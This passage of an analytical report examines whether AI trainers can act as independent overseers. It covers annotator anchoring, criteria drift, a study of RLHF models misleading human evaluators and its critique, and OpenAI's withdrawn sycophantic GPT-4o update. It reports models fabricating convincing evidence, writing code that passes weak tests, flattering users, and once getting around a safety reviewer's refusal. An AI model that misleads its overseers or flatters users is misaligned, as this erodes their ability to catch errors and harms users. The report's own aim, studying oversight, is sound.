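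To measure oversight, though, the handlers would have to review actual letters with known errors. If the four who trained the model approve more of the wrong letters than the fifth does, and the difference persists when they swap places, the double role is probably harmful. If all five approve the same wrong letters, the comparison will show no difference even though the oversight is poor. To detect that, the insurer would need a reviewer who learned the rules elsewhere, or an answer key based on the policy itself.

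*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis showing that developers of major models virtually stopped describing their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. Without this information, outsiders can rarely tell whether the people who praised a model also helped to train it.

### When the annotator follows the model

Many companies now have a model propose a label and a person approve or change it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects the labels. The 410 crowdworkers in their preregistered experiment made more than 7,000 annotations.

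The main task used 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Workers decided which of 20 themes each quote contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group worked unaided. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as a list, a list described as coming from AI, or answers already highlighted. The researchers also tried suggestions from a Llama model and repeated part of the experiment with conversations from Boston.

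GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time. People spent an average of 54 seconds on a quote without them and between 66 and 79 seconds with them. Those who got suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may account for the difference. They reported understanding the task better, and they were no more likely to fail the comprehension questions.

Groups that saw GPT-4's suggestions made labeling decisions that matched 81% to 87% of them, compared with 40% for unaided groups. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent this. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 quotes to 19 when people saw the suggestions, so a health department counting themes would have drawn a different conclusion about why people got vaccinated.

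Schroeder and colleagues then scored the models against both sets of human labels, using F1. This measure combines precision, the share of the model's labels that people also gave, with recall, the share of people's labels that the model found. In its simplest form,

F1 = 2 × labels in common / (people's labels + model's labels)

Suppose people label 10 of 100 quotes as containing a theme and the model labels 20, with 6 in common. Precision is 30%, recall is 60% and F1 is 12/30, or 0.40. Their labels match on 82 of the 100 quotes, but mostly because the theme is absent, which is why researchers prefer F1 for rare labels. Now suppose other people review the model's suggestions and label 18 quotes, 16 of which the model also labelled. Without any change to the model, F1 rises to 32/38, or 0.84.

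In the experiment, GPT-4's average weighted F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who worked unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The largest increase was for "health education and support", from 0.20 to 0.76.

This doesn't prove that the suggestions made the labels worse. Unaided workers often disagreed about these themes, there was no answer key, and GPT-4 may sometimes have identified themes they had missed. But once people have seen a model's answers, their labels are no longer an independent test of it. If the insurer's handler approves 95% of drafts, that figure partly reflects how persuasive a finished letter is.

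None of these workers had trained the model, so this problem affects overseers in general. Schroeder and colleagues think that experts may be harder to sway than crowdworkers. The experiment doesn't show whether a trainer would also be harder to sway, because she knows where the model is weak, or easier, because its answers already resemble hers.

### Standards that change during grading

A model can also change what a person counts as a good answer. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues report seeing this while testing a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a model's outputs. They asked nine professionals to evaluate how well GPT-3.5 picked out well-known people and things from tweets. The professionals marked outputs as good or bad and decided which criteria the checks should enforce.

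Five of the nine changed their criteria as they graded. They added criteria when they met a kind of fault they hadn't thought of, and reinterpreted old ones to fit what the model was producing. Two people, for example, first required every item in an answer to be a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they decided it was enough if most were. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They describe it as a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading.

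People learn to judge work by seeing examples of it, and this holds for annotators even though the model they are judging may end up setting their standards. Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers revise their marking schemes once they see what students get wrong, and that courts never fully settle their standards either. Annotators who keep to their original rules will miss faults they did not anticipate. One participant in the study marked two outputs as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades, which also suggests that forbidding changes would have drawbacks.

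In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2026), Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten ordinary users of such services to write criteria for a model's answers, first after reading only the question and again after reading three answers. Some of the later criteria corrected problems in those answers. For example, when an answer on weight loss recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a rule against both.

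Other criteria described what people had just read. After reading an answer that opened with a verdict on a breakfast cereal, a dietitian added a rule that answers should say right away whether a food is a good choice. Neither the dietitians nor the teachers had mentioned visual formatting beforehand, but afterwards the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 criteria about it and the teachers 1.8. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is drift or "overfitting", which is when a model fits its training examples too closely. They had no independent measure of whether the new criteria were better. The dietitian's rule looks like learning to me, while the criteria about formatting could be either.

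A change that loosens the standard deserves a closer look than one that tightens it, because it might let more errors through. Suppose the handler notices that some drafts promise a payment date and adds a rule against it. The rule may be wrong, but it can only make her reject more letters. Suppose she also began by requiring every refusal to quote the exclusion it relies on, but after reading hundreds that merely name it, she decides that naming it is enough. She will now approve letters she would have rejected before, and some of them might contain errors. The original rule may have been too strict, and one way to find out is to show both versions to a colleague who hasn't read the model's drafts and ask her to apply them to letters that people wrote.

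The handler's standards can start to shift while she is still rating drafts for training. Her ratings from before and after a shift then contradict each other, and the model trains on both. No study has yet followed people from training a model to overseeing it to measure how much their standards change.

### A new person or a new procedure

Replacing the overseer would remove some of these problems, but a new overseer would face the others too. The table compares the effects of two changes, bringing in a new overseer and requiring the current one to record her own decision before she sees the model's.

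| Problem | Would a new overseer help? | Would judging first help? |
|---|---|---|
| The model has copied one trainer's habit | Yes | No |
| The model has copied a belief that all the trainers share | Only if the new overseer doesn't hold it | No |
| The draft on the screen sways the overseer | No | Yes |
| Months of reading drafts have changed the overseer's standards | Yes, until the new overseer's standards change too | Only if she judges by criteria written beforehand |

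For a claims letter, judging first could be simple. Before opening the draft, the handler reads the customer's enquiry and the policy, and notes whether she would pay, refuse or ask for more information, and which clause decides it. She doesn't need to write the letter herself, and differences in wording don't matter. If the draft conflicts with her note, she has to work out which is wrong before she approves anything.

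The unaided group in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment shows what people decide when they haven't seen a suggestion. No group decided first and then saw the suggestion with a chance to change their minds, so we can't know from this experiment how many people would switch. But if the handler recorded her decision before seeing the suggestion, the company could at least count how often she abandoned it and how often she was right to. This takes longer than reading a finished draft, so the company might do it for one claim in ten.

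Szymanski and colleagues suggest having experts set detailed criteria before they see any outputs, which applies the same idea to standards. The handler could still add to the criteria later, but the original list would show what had changed.

Judging first has a particular weakness when the overseer is also the trainer. The handler reads a claim for a slow leak, writes "refuse", then opens the draft and finds that the model has refused too. They seem to have reached the same conclusion independently, so she may approve the letter with more confidence than if she had never written anything down. But the model learned to refuse these claims from her. Their agreement would be much better evidence if someone else had trained the model, so the insurer should give at least some of the judging-first cases to a held-out overseer.

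## Human raters checking a model trained on human approval

RLHF tends to leave a model with the mistakes its raters overlook, as with the handler's trust in clause numbers. The more of these mistakes a new overseer would also overlook, the harder the model is for her to check.

### Picking the best of 16 drafts

A small calculation shows how the trainer's problem differs from everyone else's. Suppose the insurer's model writes 16 drafts of each letter and keeps the one the claims handler would rate highest. RLHF changes the model itself instead of choosing among its drafts, but it also makes letters the handler would rate highly more likely.

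Each draft has a true quality, Q. The handler rates it Q + E, where E is her error, positive when she likes the draft more than it deserves. We assume that Q and E are independent and that both follow the standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). We also assume that the system can predict her ratings exactly, and that she would make the same error if she reread a draft.

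The handler's ratings have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 random draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, so the winning draft's rating averages 1.41 × 1.77, or about 2.50. True quality (Q) and the handler's error (E) vary equally, so each makes up half of that average, or about 1.25.

Now a second judge reads the winning drafts. Her errors are as large as the handler's and have a correlation of ρ with them. Because the winners have an average handler error of 1.249, they have an average error of ρ × 1.249 for the second judge. On average she sees

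1.249 × (1 + ρ)

If her errors are unrelated to the handler's, ρ is 0 and she sees 1.25, the correct value. If ρ is 0.5, she sees about 1.87. She and the handler are equally likely to be wrong on a random draft, but the system picked these drafts partly because of the handler's errors.

To turn this into a false approval rate, we count a draft as wrong if its true quality is below 0, and assume each judge approves any draft she rates above 0. Half of all drafts are wrong to begin with, and each judge approves a quarter of those.

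| Judge | Average rating of winning drafts | Wrong drafts approved before selection | Wrong drafts approved after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The handler | 2.50 | 25% | Almost 100% |
| Someone whose errors correlate 0.5 with hers | 1.87 | 25% | About 80% |
| Someone with unrelated errors | 1.25 | 25% | Just under 40% |

Only 1 winning draft in 17 is wrong, so selection has made the letters much better. (Q is negative only when E − Q is larger than Q + E. Selection doesn't affect E − Q, which has the same distribution as a single rating, so this happens as often as a seventeenth draw would beat the best of 16.) But the handler approves almost every remaining wrong letter, so her check is almost useless. Even the judge with unrelated errors does worse than before, because the wrong drafts that win tend to be only slightly wrong.

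The result in the handler's row holds only if she repeats her errors exactly. If half the variance in her errors came from haste or mood, the errors in her second reading would correlate only 0.5 with those in her first, and she would do no worse than the stranger in the middle row. Under this model, the double role does harm only if a trainer's errors resemble her own earlier errors more than they resemble other people's.

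People may not be so consistent. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's preferences between pieces of unfamiliar text, and they missed 91% of the swaps. A rater with such loosely held preferences might not repeat her earlier errors, but she might also accept whatever is on her screen. A mistaken belief about slow leaks would probably be much more stable than those preferences.

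### Testing it on real overseers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how well people could check a model's work before and after the model was trained on human approval. They used a reading task and a programming task whose answers they could mark as right or wrong.

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The researchers cut each question down to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, had to choose one and argue for it. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of hard coding problems, and used a coding model of the same size. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the official tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

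The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned from people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments in an earlier study. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies and pick the better one. For programming, there weren't enough human ratings to train a reward model. The researchers' evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests to check each program, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests.

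Thirty-five people recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then checked the reading answers. Ten students with Python experience checked the programs. The evaluators had three minutes to check each answer and ten to check each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They could consult the passage or run their own tests. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and none of them saw the same question twice.

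| Task and source of reward | False approval rate, before and after | All mistaken verdicts, before and after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier verdicts on similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

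After RLHF, people approved more of the models' outputs, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase in false approvals. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after RLHF, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people. The programmers also spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them.

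The evaluators' explanations show that before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or self-contradictory. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs also became harder to read and more likely to pass the sort of tests people write. One passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones.

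Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers instead of the imperfect rewards. These models became more accurate, and the false approval rate rose much less. This suggests that the increase in the main experiment came from the imperfect rewards, not from further training alone. However, the reading evaluators were poor judges even before RLHF, misjudging more than 40% of the answers, compared with 50% for random guessing. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, so in three minutes the evaluators had to rely heavily on the argument.

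### Errors that strangers share

These overseers hadn't trained the models they checked. The reading rewards came from participants in an earlier study and from Chatbot Arena users, and the programming reward came from an automatic test. The experiment is therefore evidence about mistakes that people share, not about self-review. It didn't test the people who gave the ratings, so it can't show whether they would have approved even more wrong answers.

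The programming task comes a little closer to self-review, because the researchers based the reward on their evaluators' habits. But the evaluators never rated the model's programs to train it, and they had no reason to think of the model as theirs.

The paper's figures for programming give a rough idea of how much error people share. Two evaluators' verdicts on a program had a correlation of 0.63, while an evaluator's verdict and the truth had a correlation of 0.49. If two people agreed only because both were tracking the truth, their verdicts would have a correlation of 0.49 × 0.49, or about 0.24. The correlation between their verdicts after allowing for the truth is

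(0.63 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.51

This is almost the same as the 0.5 in the best-of-16 example. The match is partly luck, and the calculation treats all evaluators as equally accurate. But the result suggests that a second programmer with similar training and the same ten minutes is far from an independent check.

An AI judge may not be independent either. In a survey reported in *Alignment Tampering* (2026), people chose the best and worst of four chatbot replies. GPT-4.1 ranked the person's best reply above their worst in 75% of cases. In 36% of samples, people chose a biased reply as best and an unbiased one as worst, while the reverse happened in 1.3%. The biased replies may have been better in other ways, though.

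### The critics' repairs

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the training caused much of the result. They re-ran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward and, as in the original experiment, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their model gave the same letter for about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released also chose B 88.5% of the time.

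Chandna and colleagues found two problems in the code. First, the training program cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened version was enough to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it was not enough for 88.6% of the training stories and 86.4% of the validation stories, so in most cases the model being trained could only guess.

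Second, the reward model scored each argument without access to the story. It had only the question and the two options, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The reward model based on earlier verdicts had also learned to score answers without the stories. Under these conditions, a model that can't find the right answer has few ways to increase its reward other than becoming more convincing.

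The critics then fixed the training. They gave both models the full stories, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read much longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering, and instructed the reward model to accept quotations only if they matched the story. As the reward increased, accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%. In the original, it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

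Since the critics had made several changes at once, they ran another version that kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the stories accounts for most of the improvement. But the critics define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and that no longer happened. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the missing stories were entirely responsible for the reward hacking, because it didn't return when the stories were missing again. The new model or the new prompts must have mattered too. The critics say that either explanation would make the original result fragile.

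Their definition also leaves out a case that matters for oversight. If the reward rises while accuracy stays near 50%, the model may still be getting more persuasive, which would raise the false approval rate. Only human evaluators could settle this, and the critics didn't recruit any. They re-ran only one of the three settings. Each run of the repaired version took eight high-end processors about three days, which was a lot for their academic budget.

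The critics found that training on the programming task cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit might have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. But the critics didn't re-run this task, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

### The reply

The forum version of the critique includes a reply from the original researchers, who don't seem to have published a separate one. They say the flaws in the reward were deliberate and describe the experiment as a "model organism", a system that researchers build with a known weakness in order to study it. Because they didn't instruct the model to deceive or explicitly reward it for doing so, they still regard the deception as unintended.

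They also defend the setup as realistic. Popular training software often cuts long texts, and many companies can't afford to train without doing so. They hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. The critics had already objected to this comparison. Judges in the earlier study that supplied the verdicts didn't see the whole story either, but they had other help, including a tool that checked quotations.

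The reply makes a reasonable case for the experiment but not for the paper's description of it. The paper says it studied a "standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasts its approach with work that uses deliberately flawed rewards. A reader commented on the critique that papers citing the experiment also treated it as a natural example. An appendix table does omit the story from the reward model's inputs. However, it also omits the story from the answering model's inputs, although that model was given part of it, so readers could not tell what either model received.

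### What the experiment still shows

The critique doesn't challenge the human measurements. After training, people who hadn't trained the model themselves approved more of its wrong answers. If a company's raters can't check the facts, the model it trains on their ratings may become harder for other people to check too. This could happen at the insurer if the handler rated drafts in the spring without opening the customer's policy.

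The experiment no longer supports the broader claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, or that the effect is usually around 20 points. The programming result is probably the stronger of the two, though it comes from only ten evaluators and has a p-value of 0.049. The critics accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. They say models have already done so in products trained on users' reactions rather than paid annotators' ratings. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 involved user ratings.

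The repaired model still gets 28% of its answers wrong, and nobody has tested how many of those wrong answers a person would approve. The repair could have had the same effect as selection in the best-of-16 example, which made wrong drafts much rarer but also harder to catch.

Even so, the customer might be better off. Before RLHF, about 51% of the critics' model's answers were wrong. If people approved 46.7% of those, as they did in the original experiment, 24% of all answers would be both wrong and approved. After the repair, 28% of answers are wrong, so even if people approved 70.2% of those, the share that is both wrong and approved would fall to 20%. Most of the protection would then come from the model, and less than before from the overseer, which matters if the model is later given a kind of claim it handles badly.

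### Human studies since then

No later study has repeated the experiment with its faults fixed and with human evaluators. The closest is *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which tested shopping chatbots on 200 people. Each person had to buy a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot had information about which products had the feature, but the customer had to ask for it.

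The researchers trained one chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after the rater had also seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's needs. In both cases the rater was an AI model standing in for a customer.

| Result with human customers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
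| Satisfaction straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The customers initially liked the two chatbots about equally, so their first ratings would have been useless for choosing between them. This fits the idea that a model can exploit weaknesses shared by its rater and its later judges. But unlike the handler, who can open the policy, the customers couldn't look up the features. The experiment also had no group using an untrained chatbot, so it shows that immediate ratings are worse to train on than informed ones, but not that training on them made the chatbot worse than it was before.

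*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF. The share of its answers with a perfect rating rose by 48% to more than 80%, and all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured became more common. These included empty rhetoric and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). These results describe what the model wrote and don't show how many errors an overseer would miss.

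The method in the 16-draft example is called best-of-N selection, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides a real example. A reward model learned from 56,283 conversations which replies had changed people's minds. The system then generated at least 12 replies at each turn and used the one the reward model predicted would be most persuasive. With open-source models, this shifted new participants' opinions by a further 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

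What had worked on the first group therefore also worked on strangers, though with some loss of accuracy. The effect was smaller for the leading commercial models, averaging 0.63 points. The inaccurate claims may have been a by-product rather than what persuaded people, since a model that the researchers told to make things up made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) got a different result with 835 people in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. Training a model to imitate persuasive arguments made it more persuasive than a version trained only on conspiracy texts, but the effect was small (d = 0.30, or 0.30 standard deviations). Further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added almost nothing (d = 0.03). So training on human reactions doesn't always make a model more convincing.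 But both studies measured changes of opinion, and someone can change her mind about a political issue without missing a mistake.

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to help people judge correctly rather than to win their approval. People had to decide whether a short text was written by a person or by AI, with a model pointing out features to look for. With explanations from standard models, they were right only 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers collected 21,263 of these decisions and trained a second model to predict what people would decide after reading an explanation. They then rewarded each explanation according to how likely it was to lead people to the right answer.

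In a new experiment, people who read the resulting explanations were right an estimated 63.8% of the time, more than 8 percentage points better than with any of the alternatives, including explanations trained by RLHF. The gain came from scoring people's decisions against the correct answers, so the method needs training examples whose answers are known.

The insurer could get some of that information by having the handler rate refusal letters after customers' appeals are decided. Her mistake about slow leaks would then start to show up as overturned refusals. But this would work only when customers appeal, and a confident letter citing the wrong clause might persuade many customers not to. The insurer would therefore also need someone to check a random sample of unchallenged refusals.

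## OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. By Monday the company was withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people at the expense of honesty. OpenAI had relied partly on users' approval both to train the model and to decide to release it. Some of its own testers had doubts but no power to stop the launch.

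OpenAI published two explanations, a brief one on 29 April in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and a detailed one on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Most of what we know beyond that comes from a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

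### What changed in training

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies, alongside changes to the model's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. A user asks about a weak business plan. The main reward signal scores an honest reply at 8 and a flattering one at 6, while users' clicks score them at 5 and 9. If clicks make up 10% of the total reward, the honest reply wins by 7.7 to 6.3. A change that raises their share to 25% leaves it ahead by 7.25 to 6.75. A second change of the same size takes the share to 40%, and flattery wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Either change alone would have passed a test. (OpenAI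 hasn't published its real weights.)

OpenAI says the clicks "likely" amplified the shift, and neither account describes a training run without them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

The model's written instructions may also have contributed to its flattery. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt, the hidden text that precedes each conversation. His version included the instruction to "match the user's vibe". If it was genuine, some of the flattery came from an instruction rather than from users' ratings.

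### What the checks found

OpenAI made several versions of the update and compared a handful of them in a live trial (an A/B test) with a small share of users. The winning version became known inside the company as HH.

| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Among the best of the candidates |
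| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model feels to talk to | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |

None of these checks measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and researchers at the company were working on related problems. But they hadn't turned that work into a launch test. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

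### Users as trainers and judges

Training and the trial both relied on one kind of signal from one population, rather than on one person in two roles. Most people in the trial had probably contributed little or nothing to the training data, and they had no reason to feel protective of the model. Because a taste for flattery is probably common, they were more like the stranger in the best-of-16 example whose errors partly matched the handler's.

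Training and the trial shared measures as well as tastes. Both used thumbs-up clicks and, apparently, side-by-side preferences. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and trained GPT-4o on their choices. The report adds that engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

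The trial was still a reasonable test of whether people would like the update, but it was poor evidence that the update was good for them, because training had already pushed the model towards whatever earned their approval.

Users also exposed the problem within days, though. One asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so the majority may have still liked HH. Or one flattering reply may be pleasant and only a long run of them irritating, which would fit OpenAI's statement in April that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In that case, the company could have learned more by asking the same people later, as with the shopping customers whose satisfaction fell once they knew what they had bought.

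### The testers who couldn't stop the launch

The two main accounts differ on how clearly testers warned of sycophancy. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing and some testers were more worried about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which ran the vibe checks, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees told them the team had set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

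Both sides' accounts may be biased. Testers may remember their warnings as more specific than they were, and OpenAI looks better if it ignored vague unease than if it ignored a specific warning. Both sides agree that some testers disliked the model before launch and that OpenAI released it anyway.

These testers weren't independent of training in general. OpenAI describes them as "experienced model designers", and the Model Behavior team had spent years shaping ChatGPT's voice. Given the self-review threat, we would expect them to be lenient, yet they were more critical than the users. Knowing how the model was supposed to sound probably helped. This is only one case, however, and they may have been judging other people's change to the rewards. People can be quite critical when a colleague changes something they feel is theirs.

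OpenAI doesn't say who made the final decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and the rate at which people returned to the chatbot had become an important measure for his team. Several measures, including that one, were favourable. Testers sensed that something was wrong, but their impressions couldn't block a launch the way safety evaluations could.

Overruling the testers may not have looked reckless. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers object to 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones, because any new style can feel odd at first. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 8 bad ones and 27 good ones, so an update they object to would have about a 23% chance of being bad.

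Suppose the update then does well in a trial. If 90% of good updates do well in trials but only 30% of bad ones do, the chance that this one is bad falls from 23% to 9%. But if users enjoy the fault, bad updates do as well as good ones and the chance stays at 23%. At 9%, delaying the update makes sense only if releasing a bad one does about ten times as much harm as delaying a good one, whereas at 23% a little over three times as much is enough. So the mistake in this example is to treat the trial as independent evidence against the testers' judgement.

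The testers weren't really overseers of this launch, because they had no power to block it. A decision-maker who follows testers only when the metrics agree with them will never change a decision because of what they say. The testers' warning didn't protect anyone from HH, but it did give OpenAI a reason to change its rules afterwards. That was useful, although it depended on the company admitting that it had been wrong.

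The drawback of a full veto is that, in the example, it would stop 27 good updates along with 8 bad ones. Testers could instead have the power to delay a launch until someone has tested for the fault they suspect. For HH, this might have meant giving the model a few hundred bad ideas and counting how many it praised.

### The withdrawal and the promises

OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery, then began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day. It described the restored version as more balanced. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this version, a March update known internally as GG, was sycophantic too. OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding. Chief executive Sam Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates, so the withdrawn update probably wasn't the first sycophantic version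 to pass the checks.

The chatbot's flattery risked more than annoying users. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had experienced mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The withdrawn update, HH, was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases.

In its May account, OpenAI promised to treat problems in areas such as deception, hallucination and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when trial results looked good. It said it would give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy, improve its live trials and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce subtle changes and explain known limitations. Its April post had promised users a choice of personalities.

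### What has happened since

OpenAI soon had tests for sycophancy and published results that August in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of conversations, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early live trials, sycophantic replies were less common with GPT-5's main model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

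These are large improvements, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't say in the card's section on sycophancy whether the same grader produced both the reward and the test results. If the same grader produced both, it could miss the same kinds of flattery in the test that it missed in training.

Outside tests are somewhat reassuring about a related problem, how models respond to users' mental health issues. In October 2025, the nonprofit Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found that GPT-5 detected these issues better than GPT-4o, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. An MIT lab that had previously worked with OpenAI also found clear improvements in simulated crises. That month, OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80%.

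However, many users wanted the old personality back, and Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). In a notice reproduced in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI said it was making GPT-5 warmer in response to feedback, and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. This time the company at least announced the change and cited a test. But in October, Turley told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-4o was due to be retired on 13 February 2026, when by OpenAI's figures 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day.

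While training "Nerdy", one of the promised personalities, OpenAI unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI began investigating after users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked for them to be included. OpenAI didn't find the cause until after GPT-5.5 had begun training, so the problem spread to that model too. This fault was far less serious than sycophancy, but a reward had again had an unintended effect that OpenAI noticed only after release.

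OpenAI has since developed a better way to look for such faults before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which engineers take real conversations with an older model, remove its last reply and have the new model write another. A separate AI grader then counts how often particular kinds of misbehaviour appear. If the grader's instructions covered flattery, this method could have measured how often HH flattered people, whether or not they enjoyed it.

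The researchers tested the method on 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Across several releases, it correctly predicted the direction of change in 84% of cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming nothing would change. Its worst forecast put one kind of misbehaviour at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, when the actual figure was 35.2. The method replaces only one reply at a time, so it may miss flattery that builds up as a user and the new model respond to each other.

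OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that by September 2026 the company also required Astra to pass alignment evaluations before employees could use it. The card also describes several tests that researchers built only after training had finished, so the developers couldn't have trained Astra on them. In one of these, the previous model tried to get around a safety reviewer's refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. But these tests concern AI agents that ignore restrictions, and there seems to be no public example since 2025 of testers' impressions alone stopping a launch.

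Outsiders still can't fully check whether the changes have worked because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they generally can't see the private conversations that provide the best evidence. OpenAI tried its replay method on 100,000 publicly available conversations instead. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that these forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. With the public data, an independent group could spot a large increase in sycophancy but could easily miss a smaller one.

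## Auditors who check their own firm's work

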